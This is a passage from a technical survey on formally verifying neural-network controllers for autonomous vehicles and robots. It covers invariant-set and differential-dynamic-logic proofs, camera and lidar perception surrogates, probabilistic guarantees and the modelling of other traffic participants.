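These savings are useful, but they do not lengthen the horizon, which was at most 50 steps. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so the researchers kept at least three-quarters of the steps forward. With the same split, an hour of driving would still need a chain of 54,000 forward steps.

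### A set the robot never leaves

A proof can avoid the chain by using an invariant set, which is a set of states that the robot cannot leave once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the robot stays safe indefinitely. In the loop where each state is half the previous one, a tool can show that the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant by checking only one step, which takes it to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

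A proof that covers a finite time can sometimes be extended indefinitely. CORA's proof for the cart and pole covers starting positions and angles within 0.04 of zero, and starting speeds within 0.02. Eight seconds later, the position, the angle and the pole's rotation speed are all within 0.001. The requirement leaves out the cart's speed, but if that is also within 0.02 at that moment, every run is back inside the starting set. The same proof then applies to the next eight seconds and every eight seconds after that.

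Certificates give invariant sets directly. If a Lyapunov function V decreases along every path, the states where V is below some level form an invariant set. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that a tool need not check the whole region to establish this. A robot that moves continuously can leave only by crossing the edge, so the tool only needs to show that V decreases throughout a thin band there. In a discrete-time model, the robot could jump over the band in one step, so checking the band alone is not enough.

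### Reusing a proof about safe commands

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that guarantees lasting only seconds are often insufficient, since the safety of cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Their method starts with a proof, independent of any neural network, that a control envelope is safe. The envelope is a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state without choosing among them. Engineers write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and check it with a program called KeYmaera X.

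As a toy example, suppose a car must keep its position p above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. The car cannot reach zero before the next decision, when the same rule applies again, so p stays positive however many decisions the controller makes.

Before a network is added, a tool checks that the network's command lies within the envelope in every state of the invariant set. The check involves only the network, so the tool does not have to follow the robot's motion, and no error can build up over time. If the check succeeds, the envelope's guarantee, which has no time limit, also applies to the network.

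Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and these conditions can be nonlinear. Stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore break each question into linear pieces, run an existing verifier on them, and check any apparent violation against the exact formula.

### Two cars in one lane

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to motorway driving. Their model has two cars on a single straight lane. Neither reverses or exceeds a speed limit V. The automated car, at position x₁ and speed v₁, makes a decision at least every T seconds and can always brake at b or harder. The car ahead, at x₂ and v₂, may accelerate or brake at any moment but never brakes harder than B. If L is the length of a car, the main condition of the invariant is

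x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

In words, if both cars braked now, the automated car with its guaranteed minimum braking and the other with its maximum, they would stop without touching. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared, and L is 5 metres. The automated car needs 90 metres to stop and the other needs 56.25, so their positions must be more than 38.75 metres apart. If T is one second, the automated car may hold its speed only when they are more than 68.75 metres apart, because it could travel another 30 metres before it can next brake.

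KeYmaera X checked each part of the proof in under two minutes. The result holds for any values of the constants and for any behaviour of the other car within its limits, including when that car is behind. It is much broader than the competition's cruise-control proof, which covers five seconds and one prescribed braking manoeuvre.

But the networks failed the check. The verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the first network, trained in a public driving simulator, chose an unsafe action. Simulations started from sample points in those regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

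The second network was trained with frequent emergency braking and had only two layers of 16 neurons. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead.

A few of those crashes occurred even when the automated car braked, which should be impossible under the proof. The simulator's coarse Euler steps caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues also found that the "brake" action of the controllers supplied with the simulator could speed the car up, because it lowered a target speed that might still be above the car's current speed. The proof did not apply to those controllers.

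### Aircraft that must not meet

Teuber and colleagues had more success with a larger network. They checked a research version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which advises a pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either. Each of its networks has 270 ReLU units and is used after one particular earlier advisory. The other aircraft flies level, and the two must never be within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

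The check covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet in either direction, climb and descent rates of up to 100 feet per second, and encounters 6 to 40 seconds ahead. The competition's version of the problem starts from heights within a four-foot range and lasts ten steps.

The tool proved the networks safe after two of the eight earlier advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", taking about 20 minutes for each proof. After each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one example, the system told the pilot to climb, then reversed the instruction, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. The two proofs don't cover the "clear of conflict" message, and a partial search found failures after both advisories when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

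### Conditions that must last as long as the trip

These results show that a proof about a learned controller can cover more than a few seconds. The time horizon is still a problem for a working robot, because a proof with no time limit holds only if its assumptions hold indefinitely. The motorway proof relies on the brakes for the whole trip, including after a long descent or on a wet road, while a five-second proof relies on them for only five seconds.

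Small lapses in meeting the reaction time T accumulate quickly. If the car's computer makes 20 decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of missing its deadline, the chance of at least one miss in an hour is about 7%. One late decision will rarely cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers what follows. A car that cuts in from the next lane can break the invariant just as suddenly.

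Someone also has to find the invariant. For two cars in one lane, it follows from stopping distances, which engineers have understood for decades, but nobody has a comparable formula for a junction full of pedestrians and cyclists. The proofs also cover only safety, so they don't rule out a car that never moves.

The networks themselves may be the nearest obstacle. A proof by forward reachability can start from a small set of states where the controller performs well, whereas an invariant usually covers a far larger set, including rare and difficult states on which the network has had little training. Teuber and colleagues say that the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time is now the main limit on further case studies.

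### A probability for every ten seconds

If a disturbance has no firm upper limit, there may be no useful set that the robot is certain to stay inside. A proof can then give only a probability of safety over a fixed period. Suppose a robot has a 99.9% chance of staying safe in any ten seconds. An hour contains 360 such periods, and if they are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

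0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If a robot has a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each ten-second period, and failures are independent, its chance of staying safe for seven hours is about 8%. Seven hours is roughly how long a Waymo car drives in a day. To have a 99.9% chance of a safe hour, the robot could fail in only about one in 360,000 ten-second periods.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.90 injury crashes per million miles, or about one per 4.6 million ten-second periods at 20 miles per hour. A proof at the 99.9% level allows up to one failure in a thousand such periods. Not every broken requirement injures someone, but such a proof is thousands of times too weak to support a comparison with people.

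Assuming that failures in different periods are independent is questionable, since fog or a worn sensor can affect a whole trip. If failures cluster in a few hours, more hours are free of them. With a failure rate of exactly one period in a thousand, the chance of a safe hour could be from 64% to 99.9%, depending on how the failures cluster. A developer who knows nothing about the clustering can claim only 64%. Each period must also start in a state that the proof covers, so the robot must end the previous period in such a state.

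GoTube's 90% figure for the cart and pole does not compound in this way, because it applies to the whole computed tube. A correct tube holds for every run, but repeated runs may expose an error if there is one.

### Tests of longer operation

The competition could test the reachability tools on the same robots over horizons ten times as long. For a quadrotor that must hold its position, the developers would report the size of the computed set of reachable states at each step and whether any later set fit inside an earlier one. If one did, the result would hold indefinitely instead of for only five seconds. If the sets kept growing while simulated flights settled down, the tools would still have trouble with long horizons, however fast they ran.

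The next step for the logical method is to train a motorway controller for which the verifier finds no unsafe region. The two-car problem is a fair test because its envelope already exists and a network of 32 neurons is small enough to check in hours. Engineers could then run the controller in a real car on a closed track for hundreds of hours and record every departure from the model, including late decisions and weak braking. Those records would show how long the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

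## Perception by camera and lidar

The two-car motorway proof, like the competition's problems, assumes the controller receives exact positions and speeds. A robot on a street has to estimate them from cameras, lidar or other sensors. End-to-end verification includes this step, so it needs a mathematical description of what the sensor returns in every state.

### Why a camera has no formula

A camera's image cannot be calculated from the robot's state alone, because it also depends on the paint of the car ahead, how high the sun is, how wet the road is and anything else in view. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Nobody can write down that set of images, so the requirement is not precise enough to prove.

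Dividing the input space into pieces is impractical when the inputs are pixels. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 brightness values, and halving the range of each gives about 3 × 10³⁸ pieces, nearly all of which look like static. A verifier can instead start from one image and let every pixel vary slightly, which covers sensor noise. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to allow for that would also include images that no camera could take.

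A perception surrogate avoids the problem. It is usually a network that generates images from the state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, which represent everything else that affects the image. Connected to the controller, it forms one larger network that takes the state and the latent variables and returns a command. The image becomes an internal layer, so the verifier has to split only a handful of inputs. The requirement now covers every image that this generator can produce of a car five metres ahead, which is a well-defined set.

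### A runway in 128 pixels

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach on the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They collected 10,000 images from a wing camera in a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Each full colour image is 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, and the controller uses a version reduced to 128 values. A perception network estimates the aircraft's offset p and heading error θ from the small image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

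The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate the generator because the verifier could not handle the original. They divided the states into 16,384 cells. From any position on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, the computed set of states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stops changing. That region is an invariant set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

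To measure how well the generator covers the simulator's images, the researchers calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check exposed a serious fault in another generator they had trained, which produced only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof using it would have covered only a runway without dashes. The training images all show the same 200 metres in the same conditions, however, so the check cannot test how the network would respond to a wet runway or one at dusk.

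Cai and colleagues later obtained tighter sets by keeping the link between each state and its command. Analysing two steps together instead of one at a time reduced the final region from 383 cells to 240, but increased the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

### Braking in ten thousand cells

The emergency-braking problem has larger images, 32 by 32 pixels, and a more complicated scene. It was also harder to verify because of how Cai and colleagues represented the states, which has little to do with images. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. After each calculation, their tool replaced the computed set with all the cells that set touched.

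A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and rolling at less than 0.3 metres per second moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the tool treats that whole cell as reachable. Because this repeats at every step, the calculation has the nearly stopped car advancing 60 centimetres per step, or 12 metres per second, until it hits the obstacle. The tool could not prove any cell safe with this method.

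Cai and colleagues improved on this by joining several control cycles into one network and returning to the grid only at the end. They proved 384 cells by joining two cycles and 2,669 by joining three. Adding a fourth would have made the network too large to analyse in a practical time. They also tried slowing the controller so that the car moved further between returns to the grid.

| Commands per second | Cells with a crash in simulation | Cells proved safe | Cells unresolved |
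|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slower controllers crashed from slightly more cells, yet the tool proved more than twice as many cells safe for them. A developer who chose the controller with the most proved cells would therefore get the one that brakes worst.

Akinwande and colleagues kept the rate at 20 commands a second and resolved every cell, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. Their procedure first runs 5,000 simulations from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it calculates forward from the cell without returning to the grid. It then splits the cell into as many as 36 pieces if the result is unclear (144 for three cells), and finally works backward from the obstacle.

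The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor). The cells the older method had already proved took under 10 of those hours, or at most 13 seconds each. The 3,868 cells it had left open took about 1,030 hours, an average of 16 minutes each. Akinwande and colleagues compare their total with 374 GPU-hours for the older method, but Cai and colleagues' appendix gives that figure for the controller with 10 commands a second, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

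### Colour images and attention layers

Cai and colleagues also analysed a colour version with attention layers, which are common in modern vision and language models. At 10 commands a second, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 776 unresolved after about 3,600 hours of computing. At 20 commands a second, Akinwande and colleagues found that the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU.

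They therefore replaced the GAN with a world model, a network trained to generate what a robot would observe. The world model has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the colour GAN, and trains in about 30 seconds. They also replaced the attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which processes small patches of the image and is easier to bound. With both changes, they verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours, settling 82% of the grid. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the other 1,825 cells. On the grey version, the last fifth of the cells took most of the time. If the same happens here, they expect the full colour analysis to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

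One experiment measured how much attention hinders verification by giving three perception networks the same colour surrogate, the same starting block of cells and 10 GPU-hours each.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Time per verified cell | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.383 m |
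| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

At a similar size and accuracy, attention roughly doubles the verification time per cell. An attention layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, and a verifier has to use looser bounds for each product. Akinwande and colleagues describe efficient bounds for attention as an open problem. The original network's distance error is less than half that of the other two, but verifying a cell takes about twelve times as long as with the convolutional network. Developers who have to give up accuracy to get a proof may make the car less safe.

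### What the generated images leave out

How much a proof with a surrogate shows depends on the images it covers, and the grey braking proof covers very few. Its GAN has four latents, each drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, so about two-thirds of each latent's values lay between −1 and 1. The proof allows only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw of all four would land in that range about four times in a billion. The latents are meant to represent changes in the surroundings, but the proof probably covers little more than one image at each distance. The taxiing proof covers much more, 64% of the range of latents that its generator was trained on.

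The generated images are also poor likenesses. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with simulator frames using structural similarity, a standard measure on which identical images score 1. The grey GAN, which is used in the fully resolved version of the problem, scored 0.449. It reproduced the average brightness but lost most of the scene's structure. The colour world model scored 0.823. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, so the GAN may have learned from a somewhat different set of frames, but a gap this large probably has other causes too.

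The colour world model also has a latent with a physical meaning, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead, so an engineer can understand what a proof over that range covers. The proof is stricter than reality in one respect, because it lets the sun jump to a new height twenty times a second. But the height of the sun is the only condition that varies. The training frames come from one simulated town, and the proof does not cover rain, dirt on the lens or a second vehicle.

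Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Their evidence that the two are alike comes from measurements on simulated frames, so applying the proof to a real car requires assuming both that the surrogate matches the simulator and that the simulator matches the street.

### From two state variables to four

Both camera problems have two state variables. With the same 100 ranges per variable, the grid for a plant with four state variables would have 10⁸ cells. The grey braking analysis took an average of 0.104 GPU-hours per cell. At that rate, 10⁸ cells would take about 10⁷ GPU-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 GPUs. A plant with six state variables would take more than a thousand years on the same GPUs. Cai and colleagues also warn that the analysis time could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions.

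Adaptive splitting may reduce this problem. One large cell is enough wherever the car is far from danger, and a tool can split some variables more than others. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests several splitting rules on camera problems with four variables. The paper's own rule tries halving a cell along each variable in turn, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs. It then splits the cell along the variable with the largest total, because that split removes the most uncertainty about what the controller will do.

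The new rule clearly helped for a cart and pole seen by a camera. The requirement concerns only the pole's angle, and one image does not show the cart's speed. But that speed affects where the cart appears in later images, and therefore the later commands. A rule based on the requirement alone split the speed 6% of the time and left 63% of the starting set unresolved after 800 seconds. The new rule split the speed 34% of the time and left 8% unresolved. Halving all four variables together left 22% unresolved.

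The same rule left 56% of the starting set unresolved on a four-variable braking problem, even though that set is tiny. The distance ranges from 6 to 8 metres and the speed from 6 to 6.4 metres per second, an area equal to four or five cells of the larger study's grid. The other two variables are constants that describe the brakes, and the horizon is two seconds. The tool had only 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, so more time would settle more of the set. Even so, the result suggests that choosing splits well reduces the computation a four-variable problem needs but still leaves a lot of it.

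### Surrogates without latent variables

Geng and colleagues also question whether a surrogate should have latents. A latent without a physical meaning has no natural limits, so the verifier may have to consider images that the camera would never produce. Their deterministic world model generates one image for each state. On four simulated systems with 96-by-96-pixel images, its bounds on how well the robot met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's.

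The drawback is that the proof assumes the camera returns the same image whenever the robot is in the same state. That holds in a simple video game but not on a road, where clouds pass and shadows move. Akinwande and colleagues object that this assumption removes the variation that makes the problem hard. Their own method, which uses a latent variable with a physical meaning, seems the better compromise, provided that researchers can add more such variables without making the analysis too slow. Each added variable is another input whose range the verifier may have to split.

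Geng and colleagues trained their surrogate partly to make the controller issue the same commands as it would on the true images, which is reasonable because the camera affects the robot only through those commands. But when they weighted this aim very heavily, the images became 2.8 to 10.8 times less accurate, while the simulated robot's path still matched. The surrogate had then learned to reproduce one controller's responses rather than the camera's images, so a developer who retrained the controller might also need a new surrogate. They used a light weight in their main experiments. On the braking car, the paths still differed from those with real simulator frames by 4.45% of the range of states, hardly better than the GAN's 5.26%.

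They also measured what made their computed sets loose. On average, the networks that draw and read the image caused between 67% and 78% of the looseness, and the plant caused the rest. For CLIPPER on the competition's problems, the plant caused most of it. Adding a camera therefore changes what tool developers need to improve.

### Geometry in place of a learned image

For simple scenes, a verifier can calculate the image from the system's state instead of learning it. Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into objects, such as the two linked arms of a simulated acrobat, and describe how each one moves across the image as the state changes. One arm rotates about a fixed point, and the other rotates while shifting with the end of the first.

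They derive linear upper and lower bounds on every pixel from these motions. Suppose a black arm (brightness 0) passes in front of a white background (brightness 1). If the arm covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel over the permitted range of angles, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Bound propagation then carries the limits for all the pixels through the controller and the plant.

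These bounds are certain to contain every image that the geometry allows, which a learned surrogate can't guarantee. The method suits Estornell and colleagues' test problems, a cart and pole, a pendulum and the acrobot, because software draws them from a few flat shapes. It might also suit painted runway markings or a barcode on a warehouse floor, but a cyclist in a flapping coat can't be described this way.

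### Proofs that assume a limit on the error

Another approach leaves the image out of the closed-loop proof. The engineer assumes that the perception network's estimate is never wrong by more than some amount ε, and proves that the robot stays safe for every error within that limit. The grid method that the rover study compared with NNV is designed for controllers that act on such uncertain estimates of the state.

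A simple controller might brake fully once its estimate of the distance falls below a threshold. At 20 metres per second, the model car needs 25.2 metres to stop, and it may travel another metre before the next image arrives. If the estimate can exceed the true distance by ε metres, the threshold must be at least 26.2 + ε metres. An error of 0.4 metres, close to the average for the smaller colour networks, raises the threshold only slightly, to 26.6 metres.

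But an average error does not limit the error on any single image. If the network once mistakes a dark lorry for open road, its error is tens of metres and the car starts braking far too late. Establishing a limit for every possible image would require a description of those images, which is the original difficulty. The assumption is still useful because it keeps the closed-loop proof small and lets other engineers gather evidence about the error separately, from labelled photographs.

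That evidence is better suited to estimating a probability than to setting a limit. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses images that Boeing provided for TaxiNet, the perception network of its experimental taxiing system. Earlier work had used the data to model how often the network errs and to calculate the chance that the aircraft behaves unsafely. The newer study builds separate models for bright and dark images, so that good results in daylight cannot hide poor ones at dusk. As with failures over a whole trip, errors in successive images are rarely independent, and a controller that recovers easily from one bad estimate may not recover from a hundred in a row.

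### Lidar on a small racing car

Lidar is easier to model than a camera when the surroundings are simple, because each ray returns a distance. If a flat wall is one metre away at its nearest point, a ray at an angle θ to the shortest line to the wall returns 1/cos θ metres. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) used this geometry to verify a self-driving car, about a tenth of full size, in corridors with right-angled turns. It was also one of the few studies to run the verified networks on the real car.

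The car's four state variables are its two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. Its lidar returns 1,081 rays, and a network turns some of them into a steering command ten times a second. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. It must never come within 0.3 metres of a wall.

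Even this simple sensor's readings are hard to bound. With the wall one metre away, turning the car by two degrees changes a ray at 10 degrees by less than a centimetre, but lengthens a ray at 75 degrees by 58 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest went on the lidar rather than the car.

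Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that each read 21 lidar rays, and proved 7 of them safe. They also tried two networks with 41 rays. For the smaller one, they divided the range of starting positions into 100 pieces, each 2 millimetres wide, and the proof finished for 98 of them. Verification failed for the larger one and for both networks with 61 rays. The tools could therefore handle about 4% of what the lidar measures.

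They then ran each of the 12 networks on the car 20 times, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. For half of the runs, they covered most of the reflective surfaces. The rows below group the networks in two ways, by whether the proof succeeded and by training algorithm (DDPG or TD3).

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
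| 7 proved safe | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not proved safe | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

A shiny surface can deflect a lidar ray away from the sensor, so the car detects an open gap where there is a wall. The model used in the proofs did not include such deflections, so the proofs did not apply when they occurred. With one network that the researchers had proved safe, the car crashed in all ten runs when the shiny surfaces were left uncovered.

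Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the corridor resembles the model, but their counts support a weaker claim. When the surfaces were covered, the proved and unproved networks did equally well. When they were uncovered, the training algorithm predicted crashes far better than whether a network had been proved. The verifier needed smaller starting pieces for the DDPG networks it proved than for the 21-ray TD3 networks, which suggests that those DDPG networks react more sharply to their inputs. They also crashed most when rays went missing. The difficulty of verifying a network may therefore help predict how it copes with faults, even where the proof does not hold.

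The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. Later studies have concentrated on the noise. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds a small random error to each ray's distance, which represents reflections poorly because they change a reading by metres. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats reflections as adversarial noise and compares ideal scans with real ones. Both studies use 21 rays. So does the compositional study with bright and dark runways, which also analyses a simulated racing car one track segment at a time.

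### Next to a fielded sensor

These problems are small both in the number of values they process and in what the scenes contain.

| Study | Values per reading | Scene | What may vary besides the robot's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 128 | One stretch of runway in a simulator | The view along the runway, through two latents |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey braking | 1,024 | One stationary obstacle | Four latents, within ±0.01 |
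| Akinwande and colleagues, colour braking | 3,072 | One stationary obstacle in one simulated town | The height of the sun |
| Geng and colleagues, braking | 9,216 | One stopped vehicle | Nothing |
| Ivanov and colleagues, racing car | 21 to 41 | Bare corridors with right-angled turns | Nothing |

A single high-definition colour image, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, has about 6.2 million values, some 2,000 times as many as the colour braking image. Lowering the resolution loses details that matter on a street. If a camera image covers a 90-degree view with 32 columns of pixels, each column is about 1.5 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres. A pedestrian would fill about a third of a column, and the stop arm of a school bus would disappear.

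The verified perception networks also process one image at a time. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* notes that speed cannot be inferred from a single image. The braking proof avoids this difficulty because its controller receives the exact speed. Waymo's encoder, by contrast, combines readings over time. The output of a network that takes the last ten images as input depends on ten past states, so a problem with two state variables could become one with twenty.

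The contents of the scene may matter more than the number of pixels. Each of these surrogates draws one kind of obstacle or none, whereas a robotaxi's perception system must find an unknown number of objects of many kinds, some partly hidden behind others. Each additional moving object would add its position and speed to the state, and more ways for objects to hide one another. None of the camera studies includes multiple moving objects, so their results give little indication of how computing time would grow.

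### Checking a surrogate against a camera

Researchers could test the weakest link, between the surrogate and the camera, without new mathematics. For each state, a verifier can calculate the range of commands the controller may issue across all the images the surrogate can produce. A team could drive a car fitted with a real camera, record its true distance and speed by other means, and check whether the controller's command for each real image falls within the range calculated for that state. This is a fairer test than comparing pixels, because a real image can differ from the surrogate's images and still produce a command within that range.

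A single command outside the range would show that the proof does not cover that car in those conditions. If a million independent images produced no such command, the team could be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, by the same calculation as for miles without a death. At 20 images a second, a rate of three in a million would mean one such command about every five hours. But successive images are far from independent, so the team would need many separate drives in different light and weather.

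The most useful experiment on scale would be to verify the braking problem with four state variables over realistic ranges, using the original attention-based network and images 32, 64 and 128 pixels across. If verification time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, larger images would mainly require more computing power, and the number of state variables would remain the obstacle. For lidar, researchers could repeat the corridor experiment with many more networks and a model that includes missing rays. The networks that pass the proof should then crash clearly less often than those that fail it, which did not happen in the first experiment.

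## Surroundings, other agents and errors in the model

Streets are also hard to model because the people and vehicles on them make their own decisions. Few closed-loop proofs include another agent that can choose its actions, and most leave out wind, worn parts and other departures from the equations of motion.

### What surrounds a verified robot

In three of the competition's twelve problems, the robot must avoid something. The table lists these three, and two others for comparison, as Sasaki and colleagues define them.

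| Problem | What surrounds the robot | What the surroundings may do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | One car ahead in the same lane | Brake on one fixed command for 5 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | One other aircraft | Fly a straight, level course |
| Navigation | One square obstacle | Stay still for 6 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | Nothing | Change the car's acceleration by up to 0.0001 |
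| Quadrotor | Still air | Nothing |

The unicycle's error is the only disturbance in the plant equations. If the units are metres and seconds, it can move the car by at most half a centimetre in ten seconds. CLIPPER accepts a disturbance at every step, but Akinwande and colleagues set it to zero for attitude control. Studies outside the competition use similar scenes. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes reachable sets over ten steps, or one second, for a six-variable quadrotor whose network learned to fly around two fixed spheres.

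Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a zeppelin through random gusts of wind. It performed very well on average, but their verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because an unlikely sequence of gusts could make it fail.

One problem does include a pilot who can choose among up to three accelerations after each advisory from the aircraft system, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over the ten steps. Some tools cannot cover them all, so the competition lets them follow a single choice at each step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA proved two of the four starting descent rates safe with the middle choice, but only one with the other. Even that second proof doesn't cover everything the pilot might do, since a milder response could lead the network to give worse advice a second later.

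### The car ahead

In the cruise-control problem, the automated car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a car travelling at 32 to 32.2. The car ahead then receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared for the remaining five seconds. The automated car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres at its starting speed.

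A car that ignored the braking of the car ahead would still meet this requirement. If it started at the closest permitted distance and held its speed, it would be about 67 metres behind after five seconds. It would break the requirement only after 6.6 seconds and hit the car ahead after about ten. The proof rules out gross errors, such as accelerating hard into the gap, but the period it covers ends before the controller needs to brake.

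The benchmark would be a real test if the car ahead braked harder. At 8 metres per second squared, the figure used earlier to illustrate the two-car motorway proof, a following car that did not react would be only about 7 metres behind after five seconds. The benchmark also excludes bends, hills, wet roads, traffic behind, and a driver ahead who brakes and then speeds up again.

It also excludes cut-ins. Adding them to the model would mean rewriting the 52-metre requirement, because no controller could meet it. If a driver moved into the lane 30 metres ahead, the automated car would break the requirement before it could react.

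### More road users, more behaviours

Each additional vehicle in the cruise-control model adds three state variables: position, speed and acceleration. It also multiplies the possible combinations of actions. If four surrounding cars can each choose once a second to brake, hold their speed or accelerate, there are 81 combinations every second and about 3.5 billion over five seconds.

Reachability tools avoid listing the combinations by computing one set that covers every choice, but the set grows quickly. In the benchmark, the range of possible positions for the car ahead widens only from 20 to 21 metres in five seconds, because its braking is fixed. If the car could choose any acceleration between −8 and 3 metres per second squared, its possible positions from a single starting point would span

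½ × 11 × t² metres after t seconds,

which is 5.5 metres after one second and about 50 after three.

A car that must allow for the worst pedestrians could do has to drive very slowly. Suppose people stand one metre from the car's path and can step out at 2 metres per second. The car then has half a second to stop before someone could reach its path. The model car in the emergency-braking problem slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it could pass at no more than about 4 metres per second, or 9 miles per hour, even with no reaction delay. Human drivers go faster because they expect people on the pavement to stay there.

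People also respond to the robot. A driver may slow down to let it merge, or speed up to block it. A proof that assumes the worst response may rule out merging in heavy traffic, while one that assumes courtesy depends on a model of human behaviour that is very hard to check.

"Safe" is also hard to define in traffic. A robot car cannot guarantee that it will never touch another vehicle, because another driver can run into it while it waits at a red light. The safety requirement therefore has to distinguish collisions that the robot causes from those it does not. Traffic rules can conflict, for example when the only way past a broken-down lorry is across a solid line. Farrell and colleagues describe MASE, a research programme that models traffic situations in a form suited to logical reasoning. One of its aims is to develop "moral traffic agents" that can resolve conflicts involving ambiguous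 rules, competing goals and hazards.

### Contracts and traffic rules

One reply is that a proof need not allow for everything other people could physically do. In an assume-guarantee contract, the engineer states what the others will do and proves that the robot is safe as long as they do it. Teuber and colleagues write such statements in the form

initial conditions → [(controller; motion)*] safe.

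This means that if the initial conditions hold, "safe" remains true after any number of rounds in which the controller decides and the vehicles then move. The assumption about the other driver is part of "motion", where it limits how that driver's car can accelerate or brake.

The best worked example among these studies is the motorway proof by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer. The proof limits what the car ahead can do with a few constants, such as its maximum braking B, which replace billions of combinations. Neither network they tested followed the rule that the proof covers.

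The less a contract assumes about other vehicles, the more road the robot needs. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example assumes that the car ahead holds a constant speed. The car behind then needs only enough room to slow to that speed, and when both travel at 30 metres per second, any gap is enough. The contract used earlier for the motorway proof is far more realistic, and with its braking figures the same two cars need at least 33.75 metres of clear road between them.

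Rules written in formal logic can also repair requirements that are impossible to meet. A rule for cut-ins might read

G(cut-in → F≤3 gap ≥ safe gap),

where G means "at all times" and F≤3 means "at some moment in the next three seconds". The automated car may then be too close for a moment, provided that it restores the gap in time. It would still need a second rule to prevent a collision in the meantime.

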